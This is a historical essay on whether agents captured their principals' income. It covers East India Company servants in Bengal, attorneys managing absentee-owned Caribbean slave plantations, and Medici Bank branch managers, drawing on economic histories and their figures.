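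Clive made self-dealing official in August 1765, when he set up the Society of Trade, which gave senior servants a monopoly of salt, betel nut and tobacco. He had returned to Bengal with orders to end corruption, and the scheme was meant to pay them so well that they would leave other private trade alone, while the Company collected duty on the Society's sales. Clive took five of the 56 shares and made £21,000 in the first year. The price of salt doubled, and the Society failed to pay duty it owed. The directors forbade the scheme as soon as they heard of it in 1766, but the council kept it going until September 1768.

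In the south, servants competed with the Company for the income of the Nawab of Arcot. The Nawab owed the Company money and borrowed from its servants at very high interest to repay it. Menon, in *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis*, describes how the Nawab let these lenders collect the land revenue of fertile districts as security. The lenders became enormously wealthy at the peasants' expense.

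### Getting the money home

A servant with a fortune in rupees still had to turn it into pounds. He could pay the rupees into the Company's treasury in India and receive a bill of exchange, a promise that the Company would pay him in London. The Company spent the rupees on cloth, shipped it home, and counted on selling it for enough to pay the bill.

Robins estimates that the Company's servants sent home only £79,000 in 1756, but an average of £500,000 a year from Plassey to 1784. That average comes to nearly £14 million over the period. In 1770–71 alone they sent home £1,086,255. The highest dividend of the period, 12.5 per cent, paid shareholders a total of about £400,000 a year, so in a typical year the servants sent home more than the shareholders received.

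This comparison doesn't measure how much of the shareholders' income the servants captured. Some of the money came from lawful trade, and much of the rest came from Indians who would not otherwise have paid it to the Company. The figures also leave out whatever servants spent or lost in India. The bills were real loans, for which the Company received goods it could sell, but they were dangerous because they fell due whether or not the goods had sold. The problem of remittance outlasted the worst abuses. *Trade and Finance in the Bengal Presidency 1793-1833* records that between 1785 and 1793 the Company had to set aside part of its shipping space for sending private fortunes home.

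### Bengal's taxes and the crisis of 1772

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nawab's nominal overlord, granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Customs revenue now belonged to the Company, so a servant who evaded duty was taking money directly from the shareholders. Clive forecast a clear gain of £1,650,900 a year. Over the next six years the Company collected more than £20 million, but its surplus was £4 million, or about £670,000 a year.

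Clive had told his agents to buy Company shares before he completed the deal. They bought stock with a face value of £30,000 for a little over £51,000, before the news reached London. A share with a face value of £100 rose from £165 in April 1766 to £276 in December 1768. The shareholders who sold to them missed this gain, so in this case a servant did profit at shareholders' expense.

The shareholders wanted their part of the new wealth at once. In September 1766 they raised the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent against the directors' wishes, and the following May they voted for 12.5 per cent. Parliament then limited it to 10 per cent, and the government took £400,000 a year from the Company. Parliament later relaxed the limit, and by March 1771 the dividend had climbed back to 12.5 per cent.

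Shareholders could dismiss a bad manager only by winning a vote, and some of the votes belonged to Company servants and their friends. Each shareholder had one vote, however large the holding, so a rich enough manager could buy more votes by putting shares in other people's names. When Laurence Sulivan, the Company's leading director, stopped Clive's payments of £30,000 a year, Clive divided his shares among more than 220 nominal owners. Sulivan created another 160 votes and narrowly won in 1763. A year later the shareholders threw Sulivan out, resumed Clive's payments for ten years and sent Clive back to Bengal to restore order.

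The new territory was also expensive to hold. During the 1760s the number of Company soldiers grew fourfold and the number of officers tenfold, as men joined for a share of the plunder. In 1770–71 the Company's military and commercial spending in Bengal reached £3,210,000, one and a half times its revenues there. Some of that money bought goods for sale in London, so the gap was not all a loss, but the Company needed credit until the goods sold.

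In June 1772 a London banker fled his debts, a large Scottish bank failed, and credit became scarce across Europe. The Company had to postpone its September sale. A boycott in the American colonies had already damaged its tea trade. It owed more than £1.5 million in bills, many of them to its own servants, as well as £300,000 to the Bank of England and nearly £1 million in taxes to the government. By August the directors were secretly asking ministers for at least £1 million. In December the shareholders had to accept a 6 per cent dividend, and in 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million.

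The servants were partly to blame for this. Their bills were the largest single debt, and their overcharging and wars had raised the Company's costs. But the government had also been taking £400,000 a year, and the shareholders had been drawing up to £208,000 a year more than under the old 6 per cent dividend. Without the banking crisis, the Company might have been able to keep borrowing for longer.

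How much a shareholder lost depended on when he bought. An investor who paid £133 for a share in January 1757 could have sold it for £122 in July 1784, after collecting between £6 and £12 10s a year in dividends. This was a modest return from a company that had acquired the taxes of Bengal. Someone who bought at the peak of £276 had lost more than half the purchase price by July 1784.

The people of Bengal lost far more than the shareholders did. Tax collection rose from £606,000 in the year before the Company took over to a peak of £2.5 million two years later. When the rains failed in the second half of 1769, Company servants bought up rice. One rupee bought about 240 pounds of rice at the start of the famine, but only six pounds by June 1770. One junior servant made over £60,000. The Company spent 90,000 rupees (roughly £11,000) on relief in a country of some 30 million people.

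Hastings estimated in 1772 that 10 million people had died in the famine. The historian Rajat Datta has since argued that the toll was 1.2 million. Despite the deaths, the council reported in February 1771 that it had increased revenue, and Hastings later admitted that officials had kept collections up by force. Drought started the famine, but taxes, hoarding and the lack of relief made it far worse.

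### Did private trade also serve the owners?

Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, defends the practice of letting servants trade for themselves as well as for the Company. Servants used the Company's resources in their own trade, so a servant who was dismissed would lose much more than his pay. This gave him a reason to do the Company's buying and selling properly. Hejeebu concludes that private trade and dismissal made the contracts work, and that salaries and the bonds servants signed beforehand did little to enforce them.

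This fits the honesty condition, since a servant with a salary of £20 and trading profits of £500 had a lot to lose. *Job design and the benefits of private trade* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2004) argues that this kind of freedom can also keep less able people from taking the job when reputation matters, and compares the Company's servants with American university teachers.

The argument works best for the years before Plassey, when private trade was a steady income that a servant would lose with his post, and a strong nawab could punish some abuses himself. After 1757 a councillor might make more from one change of ruler than from many years of trade. The threat of dismissal would then have had little effect, because he could take the money home before the directors in London had read about the affair.

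Erikson and Bearman argue instead that captains benefited the Company by disobeying it. They used ships' logs, journals and other records to trace 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, port by port. Captains did not write down their offences, so the researchers inferred private trade when a ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded ships that only shuttled between two ports, since the Company sometimes hired ships out to Armenian or Indian merchants for such trips. By this test, captains traded privately on 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764.

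One check is the captain's experience, since a captain trading for himself needed to know local officials, customs and bribes. Of the 41 voyages whose captains knew four or more of the regions on their route, 27 (66%) counted as private trade, compared with 66 of the 367 (18%) whose captains knew only one. The share was higher, at 79 of 303 (26%), for captains with no relevant experience, probably because beginners often missed the sailing season by mistake.

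The researchers then mapped all the ports linked by the Company's ships in each four-year period and removed the private voyages. This split the network into two unconnected parts in the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage, and so did removing voyages at random in 2,200 simulated networks. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports. Erikson and Bearman conclude that these captains connected separate Asian markets and gave the Company better information and steadier supplies.

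One of the captains, Henry Kent, sailed for Bengal in November 1752. He stopped in Madagascar from April to July instead of going straight to Madras, and traded guns, ammunition and alcohol there for supplies and enslaved people. The Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent put down a small revolt by his captives and took on 71 more from another ship. He then travelled between Madras, Calcutta and other ports until he had missed the season for returning, which delayed the Company's voyage by a year.

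Part of the finding follows from the definition. A ship that doubles back among three or more ports creates more links than one that goes out and comes home, so removing such ships is bound to thin the network. Erikson and Bearman matched the comparison voyages by destination, not by the number of ports visited. Their results are convincing evidence that wandering ships held the network together, but weaker evidence of how many captains wandered for private profit. The study also doesn't measure what the network was worth to shareholders. The directors paid the demurrage and tried hard to stop the delays, which suggests that they, at least, didn't think the network was worth the expense.

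The Dutch East India Company is a rough comparison. It kept the country trade for itself and tried to control its servants through a headquarters in Batavia. Erikson and Bearman, drawing on the sociologist Julia Adams, relate that Batavia became corrupt, lived off its existing business and failed to open direct trade with China. The Dutch company gradually lost ground to the English one. Tighter control therefore did not guarantee a better return, although the two companies differed in many other ways. Like the English company, the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded for furs in Canada, found that oaths and bonds did not keep its employees in line, which supports Hejeebu on that point.

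Captains' private trade faded after Plassey because the Company now had the resources to control its ships and growing competition made the captains' ventures less profitable. The benefits that Erikson and Bearman describe therefore belong mostly to the period before the servants' largest gains. A captain who found a new port might eventually help the Company, but it is hard to see what shareholders gained from a councillor's present or from a salt monopoly that did not pay its duty. Parliament's *Report from the select committee* also separated these periods, setting out to examine servants' conduct before the revolution of 1757, from then until 1765, and afterwards.

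### What Parliament changed

The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general and council, chosen by the Company and the government. Its preamble, reproduced in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management*, states that the Company's charters had not given it enough power to prevent abuses "as well at home as in India". Banglapedia's *Regulating Act, 1773* lists salaries of £10,000 a year for councillors and £8,000 for the chief justice, and a ban on presents to anyone in the civil or military service. On the earlier assumptions, a £10,000 salary would lead a councillor who expected a long career to refuse £11,400, but not one who was leaving in a year. Most of the servants who took presents and traded privately were not councillors, however, and according to Banglapedia, the act failed to stop corruption.

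Nogues-Marco (2021), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, explains that Parliament capped dividends in 1773 and directed profits and tax revenue towards the Company's debts. These measures protected the business from its shareholders as well as its servants, but the Company was soon in trouble again. The statute *1784 24 George 3 c 3 East India Company debts* describes an arrangement that allowed the Treasury to postpone £644,743 of overdue customs duties while the Company paid a 4 per cent dividend at Christmas 1783.

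Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further and put the Company's government and revenues in India under a board of commissioners answerable to ministers. The Company had to submit yearly statements of its trade, tax revenue and debts. The shareholders still owned the business, but they no longer made the final decisions on how it ruled Bengal or used the taxes.

Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786 to 1793, sharply raised official salaries and barred the men who collected taxes and judged cases from trading. The Company had tried to keep its servants honest by letting them trade, and now it openly paid them more instead. Bengal's taxpayers bore the cost before the shareholders did.

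In 1793 Cornwallis also fixed the land tax permanently. *Economy of India under Company rule* puts it at about £3 million, which was 20 per cent more than rulers had demanded before 1757, by one estimate. The zamindars, who owed the tax, received property rights in the land and could keep any later rise in rents. The Company was then in much the same position as an Irish landlord who let land to a middleman on a lease with no end date.

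The charters of 1793 and 1813 kept the ceiling on dividends and required the Company to spend territorial revenue on the army and navy first. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's trade and left it to govern India on behalf of the Crown. Nogues-Marco notes that the shareholders lost all claim to profits beyond their dividend, but that the dividend took priority over other charges on Indian revenue. Shareholders continued to receive it after the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, until the state bought out their stock and dissolved the Company in 1874.

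## Did plantation attorneys ruin the absentee planters of the Caribbean?

Enslaved people produced the income that Caribbean planters and their managers quarrelled over, and they got almost none of it. Burnard, a historian of Jamaica, writes that they worked harder than any other group in the eighteenth century, for smaller rewards, and that most led short and miserable lives. When a manager cheated an absentee, one exploiter of enslaved labour took money from another. Stopping him could help the owner without helping the enslaved people on the estate, and some of the methods owners used to stop managers from cheating made enslaved people's lives worse.

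White colonists complained about bad managers in the eighteenth century, and some modern historians used the complaint to explain the planters' decline. *'The Curse of the Caribbean'?* (Smith and Forster 2018) recounts the debate. Lowell Ragatz argued in 1931 that absentee ownership went with neglect and old-fashioned farming, and Eric Williams repeated the charge in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). From the 1960s, other historians replied that some absentees were keen to improve their estates and that estates under agents kept making money.

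### Who ran a sugar estate

An absentee's attorney or attorneys appointed the overseer, approved large purchases and shipped the sugar, often while living elsewhere on the island. The overseer lived on the estate and ran its daily work through white bookkeepers and enslaved drivers, who directed the gangs in the fields. Campbell describes the typical attorney as an educated white man in his forties or fifties who had spent at least a decade in Jamaica and worked his way up from a supervisor's job.

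A merchant in London received and sold the sugar, bought supplies for the estate and often lent the owner money. He usually took about 2½ per cent of the sale price, plus interest on the loans. The attorney's five or six per cent also came out of the sale price, so both men earned something in years when the owner lost money. Some owners paid the attorney a salary instead. *The Mountravers Plantation Community*, a history of a plantation on Nevis, records that in 1828 Lady Stapleton's attorney there received £200 a year in local currency and the manager under him £330.

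An attorney paid a commission on sales has a reason to overspend that a salaried attorney does not. With a six per cent commission, an extra £100 of sales earns the attorney £6 however much it costs to produce, but the owner gains only if it costs less than £94. If the money is spent on hiring labourers whom the attorney himself holds in slavery, he also profits from the hire.

A commission also gave the attorney a reason to overwork people. If he allowed them an easier year and sales fell by £400, he lost £24 at once. If fewer people died and later crops were larger as a result, the commission on those crops might go to his successor. Some overseers had a similar incentive because they could claim a large bonus for a big crop.

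### Simon Taylor at Golden Grove

Simon Taylor, whose letters to Chaloner Arcedekne show how little an absentee could check, became one of the richest men in the British Empire. He inherited a substantial fortune from his father, a Kingston merchant, and returned to Jamaica from Eton in 1760. *Plantations and Homes* (Petley 2014) quotes his view that managing other people's estates was "profitable" though troublesome. Taylor continued his father's business until the early 1770s and acquired three sugar estates of his own. One of them, Holland, was close to Golden Grove and cost about £100,000, much of it borrowed. He finished paying for it in 1785.

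Taylor sat in the Jamaican Assembly from 1768 to 1781 and from 1784 to 1810, and was also chief magistrate of his parish. In 1806 the governor complained that some members of the Assembly depended on Taylor for money, which gave him a worrying amount of influence there. An absentee with a grievance against such a man could not expect much help from the island's authorities.

When Taylor died in 1813, his personal property came to £806,337. This included more than £500,000 in stocks, cash and money owed to him, and 2,248 enslaved people, whom appraisers valued at £128,550. In the British Isles, only nine people who died between 1809 and 1819 left personal estates of £500,000 or more.

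Very little of this fortune can have come from the commission Arcedekne paid Taylor. By 18 April 1765 Taylor had sent or promised London 300 hogsheads (large casks) of Golden Grove's sugar. If each cask held 1,500 pounds of sugar, they were worth between £6,000 and £7,000 at the price sugar was then fetching in Jamaica. A 6 per cent commission on that is at most about £400, and Arcedekne had at least one other attorney. Even ten such commissions a year would have taken 25 years to pay for Holland.

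Taylor's fees as an attorney also seem to have mattered little later in his life. The historian Richard Sheridan estimated his income near the end of his life at £47,000 a year, including those fees. Petley puts the income from Taylor's own estates at up to £24,000. This leaves £23,000, about what half a million pounds would earn at 4½ per cent.

An attorney could also profit by supplying the estate. In April 1765 Taylor told Arcedekne that Malcolm Laing, a merchant and Taylor's fellow attorney, had sent 24 enslaved women to Golden Grove, and that no dealer on the island would have supplied similar women for under £52 each. At that price they would have cost £1,248, about three times Taylor's probable commission for the year. Laing may have charged a fair price, but Arcedekne had only Taylor's word for it.

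John Kelly, the overseer with the jobbing gang, had the more obvious conflict of interest. In May 1782, according to a web page of Taylor's later letters, *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 24 February 1783*, Taylor told Arcedekne that Kelly could have kept more of Golden Grove's people alive, "but then there would not have been any jobbing for him". His point was that each death left the estate shorter of labour and more likely to hire Kelly's gang. Taylor's promises of better conduct imply further charges, including that Kelly had used the estate's mules and cattle for his own benefit and pastured other people's mules on its land.

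Overseers also overworked people to build their own reputations. In November 1781 Taylor described how an overseer could produce large crops for a year or two by working newly bought people to death, and how the estate then declined. *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 10 October 1783* contains his complaint about such "jumping crops". An owner in England would have seen the large crops before the damage, and by then the overseer could have moved to a better post.

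Taylor was not a neutral witness, since he and Kelly were rivals for Arcedekne's trust. Kelly also can't have caused all of Golden Grove's troubles, because the estate had suffered from drought, wartime shortages of food and a hurricane in August 1781. Taylor reported that month that the storm had flattened the plantain trees and that the people were weak and crying out.

Arcedekne believed Taylor and dismissed Kelly. But Kelly had been overseer since at least 1765, when Taylor, already one of the attorneys, praised him as industrious. Either Taylor had failed to notice the abuses for many years, or he had tolerated them until he fell out with Kelly.

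Taylor promised to treat the property as a sacred trust and its people "as human creatures". He planned to buy forty more people a year, give them houses, plots of land and light work for the first year, and then put them to work on the estate. This would have made them more likely to survive that year, but his aim was to have them work for Arcedekne for longer.

### The Codringtons' managers on Barbuda

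The Codrington family, who lived in England, ran the whole island of Barbuda as a slave estate from 1738 to 1834. Barbuda was too dry for sugar and mainly raised livestock and food. Enslaved people rebelled there in December 1745 and killed the manager, McNish. Martin and Byam leased the island from 1746 to 1761, so the family exchanged an uncertain income for a rent, much as an Irish landlord did with a middleman. A leaseholder had even less reason than an owner to care how many of the enslaved people would still be alive when the lease ended.

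The family then went back to employing managers. From 1761 to 1779 Samuel Redhead was both attorney and resident manager, so the owners had no one else there to supervise him. In practice, a woman named Sarah Bullock held most of the authority. Later the family usually had both an attorney and a manager. In 1801 it dismissed a manager, William Collins, after eight years.

John James took over as manager of Barbuda in 1804. In 1809 Christopher Bethell Codrington asked Samuel Martin to oversee James's management, an arrangement that lasted until 1811. James kept his post until he died in 1826, but he stopped living on Barbuda in 1822, so for his last four years he was an absentee like Codrington. To find out whether any of these men captured income, we would need to compare what the island earned under each of them with what reached the family.

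### Watching an estate from England

From 1740, Jamaican law required anyone managing an absentee's estate to register a sworn account of each year's crop with the island's government. An owner could compare the account with what his merchant had received, which made it risky to sell sugar secretly. But the attorney supplied the figures himself, and because the account covered only the produce, it could not show that he had paid too much for lumber or hired a gang the estate did not need.

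Owners also received reports directly. In *Accounting for Slavery* (2018), the historian Caitlin Rosenthal studied the standard forms on which West Indian managers reported births, deaths, daily work and other details to absentees. Smith and Forster also describe lists of the enslaved population, statements of expenses and journals of daily work, and note that owners used these records when deciding whether to buy more people from neighbouring estates. Better records made it harder to steal from the owner and helped extract more work from enslaved people.

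Some owners visited their estates or sent an inspector. Hugh Perry Keane complained of "villainous mismanagement" on his St Vincent estate and visited it twice. In 1824 James Adam Gordon sent a special attorney to inspect Fairhall, also on St Vincent, and received a sharply critical report. In *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 29 May 1788*, the editors infer that Arcedekne also asked for information, because Taylor promised to send him a detailed plan of Golden Grove.

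The Lascelles family, among the largest owners in the Caribbean, relied more on contracts. In the 1790s its Barbados managers signed three-year contracts, put up a bond and could earn rising bonuses. The bond and the prospect of a larger bonus next year both give a manager more to lose if he is caught, as the honesty condition requires. The three-year term gives him less to lose unless he expects a renewal.

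It was harder for absentee owners to control how managers treated enslaved people. UNB Libraries' *It is unpardonable in an overseer to be a hard punisher* is about William Vassall, an American loyalist who owned the Green River estate in Jamaica. He wrote letters urging milder treatment, which he presented as good business, but they did little to reduce death and abuse on the estate. Managers whose pay or reputation depended on the crop had reason to ignore his advice, and the enslaved people had no way to tell him if they did.

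### Did agents produce less sugar?

Most planters who went home to Britain were among the more successful. In *Plantation Jamaica, 1750-1850* (2005), a study of the attorneys, Higman found that Jamaican estates run by attorneys in 1832 were less likely than others to have gone out of production by 1847. But attorneys ran the estates on the best land, as Higman pointed out, so those estates might have lasted longer whoever managed them.

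Smith and Forster got around this problem with unusually full records from St Vincent and the Grenadines. Planters there had to declare their crops for tax, and a register of enslaved people recorded whether the person making each return was the owner or an agent. Across 108 sugar estates between 1814 and 1829, agent-run estates made an average of 193 hogsheads a year and owner-run estates 144. After allowing only for the year and the location, agent-run estates still made about 45 hogsheads more.

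Because 46 of the estates had switched between owner and agent at least once, the researchers could then compare each estate with itself under different managers. In this comparison the agents' lead disappeared, and an estate made about 3.6 hogsheads a year less under an agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from about 15 hogsheads fewer to 8 more. The average crop was 178 hogsheads, so agents could have reduced output by 8 per cent without the study detecting it, but they are unlikely to have caused a loss large enough to ruin most owners.

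Owners might have chosen when to hand over to agents, for example after a run of good crops. Smith and Forster therefore looked separately at eight estates where a resident owner had died without leaving anyone to take over, since the timing of a death does not usually depend on the crop. Output dipped on some of these estates after the death and then recovered. Allowing for the dip, the estates made slightly more sugar under agents, although eight estates are too few to prove much.

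The largest gap in the evidence is that the records contain no costs. An attorney who sent home a normal crop but spent too much on producing it would look competent in this study, and a commission on sales encourages such overspending. Hired gangs were also rarer on St Vincent than in Jamaica. Smith and Forster estimate that hired workers made up between 1.5 and 3.75 per cent of the enslaved people on St Vincent's estates, while in Jamaica 6.4 per cent belonged to jobbing gangs in 1832. The study therefore provides little evidence about the abuse of which Taylor accused Kelly.

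Higman thinks attorneys served absentees well, partly to protect their own reputations. They "squeezed the maximum possible product" from enslaved people by forcing them to work more. If Higman is right, the attorneys who served owners best did some of the greatest harm to the people on the estates.

Other historians disagree about how well the estates were managed. Cateau, in *Management And The British West Indian Sugar Industry 1750*, argues that between 1750 and 1810 planters and attorneys quickly adopted the innovations they needed to survive. Gosse, in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica*, which covers 1807 to 1838, disputes Higman's view. Gosse blames planters for failing to introduce reforms such as task work, in which people could stop after finishing a set amount, and for a confused management structure that hastened their decline. Cateau and Gosse could both be right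 about their own periods, because after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, estates could no longer replace the people they had worked to death with new captives from Africa.

Burnard's *Passengers only* (2004) found that absentees were less common in mid-eighteenth-century Jamaica than historians had thought, and questioned how much they mattered in the long run.

### Prices, debt and emancipation

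The economic historian J. R. Ward estimated that British West Indian sugar estates returned around 10 per cent a year on capital for much of the later eighteenth century, but only 3 or 4 per cent during the American War of Independence. He put the return at nearly 13 per cent in the 1790s, after a revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had removed the largest rival producer from the market, and at about 5 per cent between 1820 and 1834. Attorneys ran many estates throughout, so they can't explain these swings, though they may have reduced the return in every period.

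A planter in the 1820s who owned his estate outright was therefore still making money, but one who had borrowed most of its value was not, because mortgage interest was 5 or 6 per cent. The example below uses sales of £9,000 a year, close to the average for the agent-run estates on St Vincent, but the costs and the debt are invented.

| Year | Sales | Costs | Attorney's 6% | Interest on £20,000 at 5% | Left to the owner |
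|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £9,000 | £6,000 | £540 | £1,000 | £1,460 |
| Attorney overspends by 10% | £9,000 | £6,600 | £540 | £1,000 | £860 |
| Sugar price falls by a third | £6,000 | £6,000 | £360 | £1,000 | −£1,360 |

The wasteful attorney greatly reduces the owner's income, but the estate remains solvent. The fall in price of a third wipes out the income even with an honest attorney. A fall of that size is not extreme, since sugar prices more than halved between 1815, when the Napoleonic Wars ended, and 1830. The attorney's waste would still matter in a bad year because the owner would have to borrow more.

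The Lascelles estates are a better case for the critics. According to Smith's *Managing a West Indian Interest*, the family acquired over 27,000 acres and nearly 3,000 enslaved people in the fourteen years after 1773, much of this from planters who could not repay loans from the family. In the 1790s, when sugar estates generally did very well, the Lascelles estates' profits were a low and falling share of sales, and their returns were below average. Careless or self-serving managers could explain the high costs, but so could the rundown state of estates the family had taken for bad debts. The bonds and bonuses also date from this decade. The family may have introduced these incentives because returns were poor, or the incentives may not have worked.

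Then Parliament ended slavery. From 1834 the law made most formerly enslaved people "apprentices", who still had to work for their old masters without pay for much of the week, and in 1838 it freed them completely. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. From 1846 Parliament phased out the lower duty that had protected colonial sugar against foreign sugar, much of which enslaved people still grew.

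Griffith-Hughes (2003), in a thesis on apprenticeship in Jamaica, argues that planters drove workers off the plantations by coercing them when the planters needed their cooperation. On absentees' estates, attorneys and overseers often dealt with the workers. Bad management may therefore have made emancipation costlier for the owners than it had to be, even if nobody was stealing from them.

Some absentees kept their estates through all of this, which suggests that absence alone was not ruinous. The Burtons of Norfolk, for example, inherited the Chiswick estate in Jamaica in 1788 and ran it from England for 58 years (Maguire 2024, *Plantation Slavery, Jamaica and Absentee Ownership*).

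Other families had borrowed against estates that no longer earned enough to pay the interest. As in Ireland, old mortgages and family settlements made these estates hard to sell. In 1854 Parliament passed the first of the West Indian Incumbered Estates Acts, which copied the Irish court's remedy. The West India Committee's copy of the Victorian text lists 18 sales in St Vincent and 23 in Tobago, as well as sales in Jamaica and Antigua.

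St Vincent's lieutenant-governor complained in 1854 that attorneys ran 64 of its 87 sugar estates, or 74 per cent. In Smith and Forster's records, agents of all kinds already ran the same share of estates on St Vincent and the Grenadines in 1829, so any increase in the harm attorneys did was not due to more estates being under their control. But one attorney now managed fifteen estates, whereas agents in the earlier period had typically managed one, and he can have given little time to each. Failing estates may also have been unable to keep paying for an attorney of their own.

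Managers could profit from the owners' ruin if they bought the estates cheaply, as Campbell says some did. The first estate sold under the acts was not an obvious bargain. In November 1858 a local clergyman paid £10,050 for Arnos Vale, on St Vincent, at an auction in London, much more than the commissioners had expected. The estate belonged to the late owner's widow and children and had reportedly produced nothing since 1854.

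## What part did branch managers play in the fall of the Medici Bank?

A Jamaican attorney earned his commission on sales even when the estate made a loss. Three centuries earlier, the Medici family of Florence had used an arrangement that should have worked better, in which branch managers put their own money into the business and lived on a share of its profit. Giovanni di Bicci de' Medici founded the bank in 1397, and it became the largest in Europe, with branches as far as London and Bruges. By 1492 only the branches in Florence, Rome and Lyons were left, and two years later the bank collapsed. People at the time blamed the managers, and many historians have partly agreed.

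### Partners instead of employees

Older Florentine banks such as the Peruzzi were single partnerships that paid their staff abroad a salary. The Medici made each branch a separate partnership, with its own capital and books, and kept a majority of the shares in most of them. *A Modern Look At The Banco De' Medici* (Fazzini, Fici and colleagues, 2016) uses the family's surviving papers to show who owned each branch. In 1451 the Medici held 72 per cent of the capital at Bruges, 80 per cent in London and 87.5 per cent at Geneva and Avignon. The minority partners were often the branch managers.

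A manager's share of the profit was larger than his share of the capital. When the Medici renewed the Venice partnership in 1455, the manager, Alessandro Martelli, put in 2,000 of the 14,000 ducats, a seventh of the capital, but the contract gave him a fifth of the profit. If the branch made 7,000 ducats, he would receive 1,400, of which 1,000 was the return on his money and 400 was his pay for running the branch. That pay was just under 6 per cent of the profit, about the same percentage that a Jamaican attorney took of sales. But Martelli got nothing in a year without a profit, and he could lose his 2,000 ducats.

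The Medici were more generous at Lyons, where they opened a branch in March 1466 to replace the one at Geneva. The new branch reported a profit of 8,493 scudi, the local currency, in its first year.

| Partner | Capital (scudi) | Share of profit if divided by capital | Share of profit under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medici | 8,200 | 5,616 | 3,397 |
| Francesco Sassetti | 1,500 | 1,027 | 1,843 |
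| Francesco Nori | 1,500 | 1,027 | 1,843 |
| Giuliano del Zaccheria | 1,200 | 822 | 1,410 |

On paper, the three junior partners more than doubled their money in a year. The Medici gave up 2,219 scudi, about a quarter of the profit. The Medici had agreed to this in advance, so the sum counts as captured income only to the extent that equally good partners would have accepted less.

The Medici also had several ways to control their managers. Every branch had to settle its accounts once a year and send the results to Florence. The Florence bank chose each branch's clerks, and the manager came home every two or three years to report in person. The Medici could dissolve a partnership at six months' notice. If they did, they kept the account books and the right to the name, so a dismissed manager who set up on his own could not use it. These controls should have helped to satisfy the honesty condition,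 since the post was worth a great deal and the manager's capital served as a bond.

The bond was small compared with the sums a manager could lose. The historian Raymond de Roover noted in *The Decline of the Medici Bank* (1947) that the sources of the bank's money help explain both its power and its weakness. He knew of no surviving balance sheets, but Fazzini and colleagues print one for Lyons from April 1467. It lists assets of about 108,000 scudi on partners' capital of 12,400, because the branch worked mostly with other people's money. Del Zaccheria's stake was only about 1 per cent of those assets. Partners could be liable for more than they had invested, but no one could recover more from a manager than he owned.

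### London and the price of wool

Florence's cloth makers needed English wool, and the English crown decided who could export it. The crown gave licences to foreign firms that lent it money. The Medici could hardly refuse to lend, because unemployed cloth workers in Florence might have turned on them as the city's rulers in practice. Wool also helped the bank settle accounts between its branches. Money tended to flow south to Italy, partly as payments to the Pope, and buying English wool was the main way to send some of it back north.

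In 1467 the Medici sent Angelo Tani, a former manager at Bruges, to examine the London books. Tani found that King Edward IV owed the branch £10,500 and the English nobility another £1,000, while £7,000 more was tied up in goods sent out for sale. The branch's capital in 1451 had been £1,000. It was borrowing from other Medici branches at high interest to keep going.

Tani pressed the debtors and went home in the spring of 1469, satisfied that he had put the London branch in order. But the king, who had paid off part of his debt, took new loans and bought silk on credit. Then civil war left him unable to repay. The best he could do was let the Medici export wool free of duty until the debt was cleared. Canigiani, the branch's manager, had also lent heavily to the king's Lancastrian enemies, many of whom died in the war. The Medici finished winding up the branch in 1478, with losses of 51,533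 florins.

Much of this loss was a cost of doing business in England. A more careful manager might have lent the king less, but without any loans he would probably have had no wool to ship. The need for wool does not justify the loans to the king's enemies, which look like bad judgement. Canigiani may have been careless, but that alone doesn't mean he captured the Medici's income.

In *Lorenzo de' Medici's London branch*, Holmes (1996) warns that de Roover's account of the branch is not final, because it uses none of the unpublished records in London and passes over many of the relevant ones in Florence.

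### Tommaso Portinari at Bruges

Tommaso Portinari lost his father, a Medici branch manager, as a child and grew up in the household of Giovanni's son Cosimo de' Medici. He then worked at the Bruges branch for more than 25 years without rising above assistant manager, apparently because Cosimo did not trust him. After Cosimo died in 1464, Portinari became manager at 40, with help from his brothers, who had long run the Milan branch.

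The original Bruges contract forbade loans to princes. Cosimo's son Piero repeated the ban and told Portinari to get rid of two galleys he had bought. But Piero died in 1469, and two years later Sassetti, by then the bank's general manager in Florence, helped get the ban lifted under Piero's son Lorenzo. Portinari's new contract limited his loans to Charles the Bold, the duke of Burgundy, who ruled Bruges, to £6,000 groat (Flemish money), twice the branch's capital in 1451. Portinari lent freely to him anyway. One account puts the duke's debt at £9,500 in 1478 and a memorandum by Lorenzo puts it at £16,150, both of which exceed the limit.

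Charles died in battle in 1477, and the branch never recovered the loans. Portinari then lent to Charles's successor, Maximilian of Austria, who eventually repaid a small part. Portinari also took on the toll at Gravelines, which never made much money, and lost more on the galleys through shipwreck and piracy.

The loans had made Portinari a councillor to the duke. *Charles the Bold in Italy* (2005) has a chapter about him, *Relations with Florence and The Activities of Tommaso Portinari*, which points out that he was serving two masters. It also treats the extent and wisdom of the loans as still controversial, and Boone's *In defence of a medieval banker* (2021) defends him. The case for him has some basis. The Burgundian court was an important customer for Florentine silk, and a banker whom the duke disliked would have sold less of it. Portinari was also sometimes cautious. When the Rome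 branch kept sending him alum, a mineral that cloth makers needed to fix dyes, he refused to take more until he had sold his stock, because he thought the Pope's mines were flooding the market.

Portinari's handling of the wool trade is harder to defend. After the London branch failed, the Medici put its business under the Bruges branch. According to Lorenzo, Portinari brought over everything except the profitable wool trade, which went into a separate partnership. He owned 45 per cent of that partnership and only 27.5 per cent of the Bruges branch. So for every 1,000 florins the wool earned, he received 450 instead of 275, while the Bruges partners were left with London's bad debts. If Lorenzo described the arrangement correctly, Portinari captured the owners' income, much as East India Company servants later did by keeping the best trade for themselves.

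Towards the end Portinari also refused to return some deposits, insisting the money had been an investment in the partnership. He claimed that Tani was a full partner, and therefore liable for part of the losses, although Tani had never signed the contract. By this time Portinari had obtained such favourable terms that he lived in Florence and went to the Low Countries only on business, so the branch's manager was absent as well as its owners.

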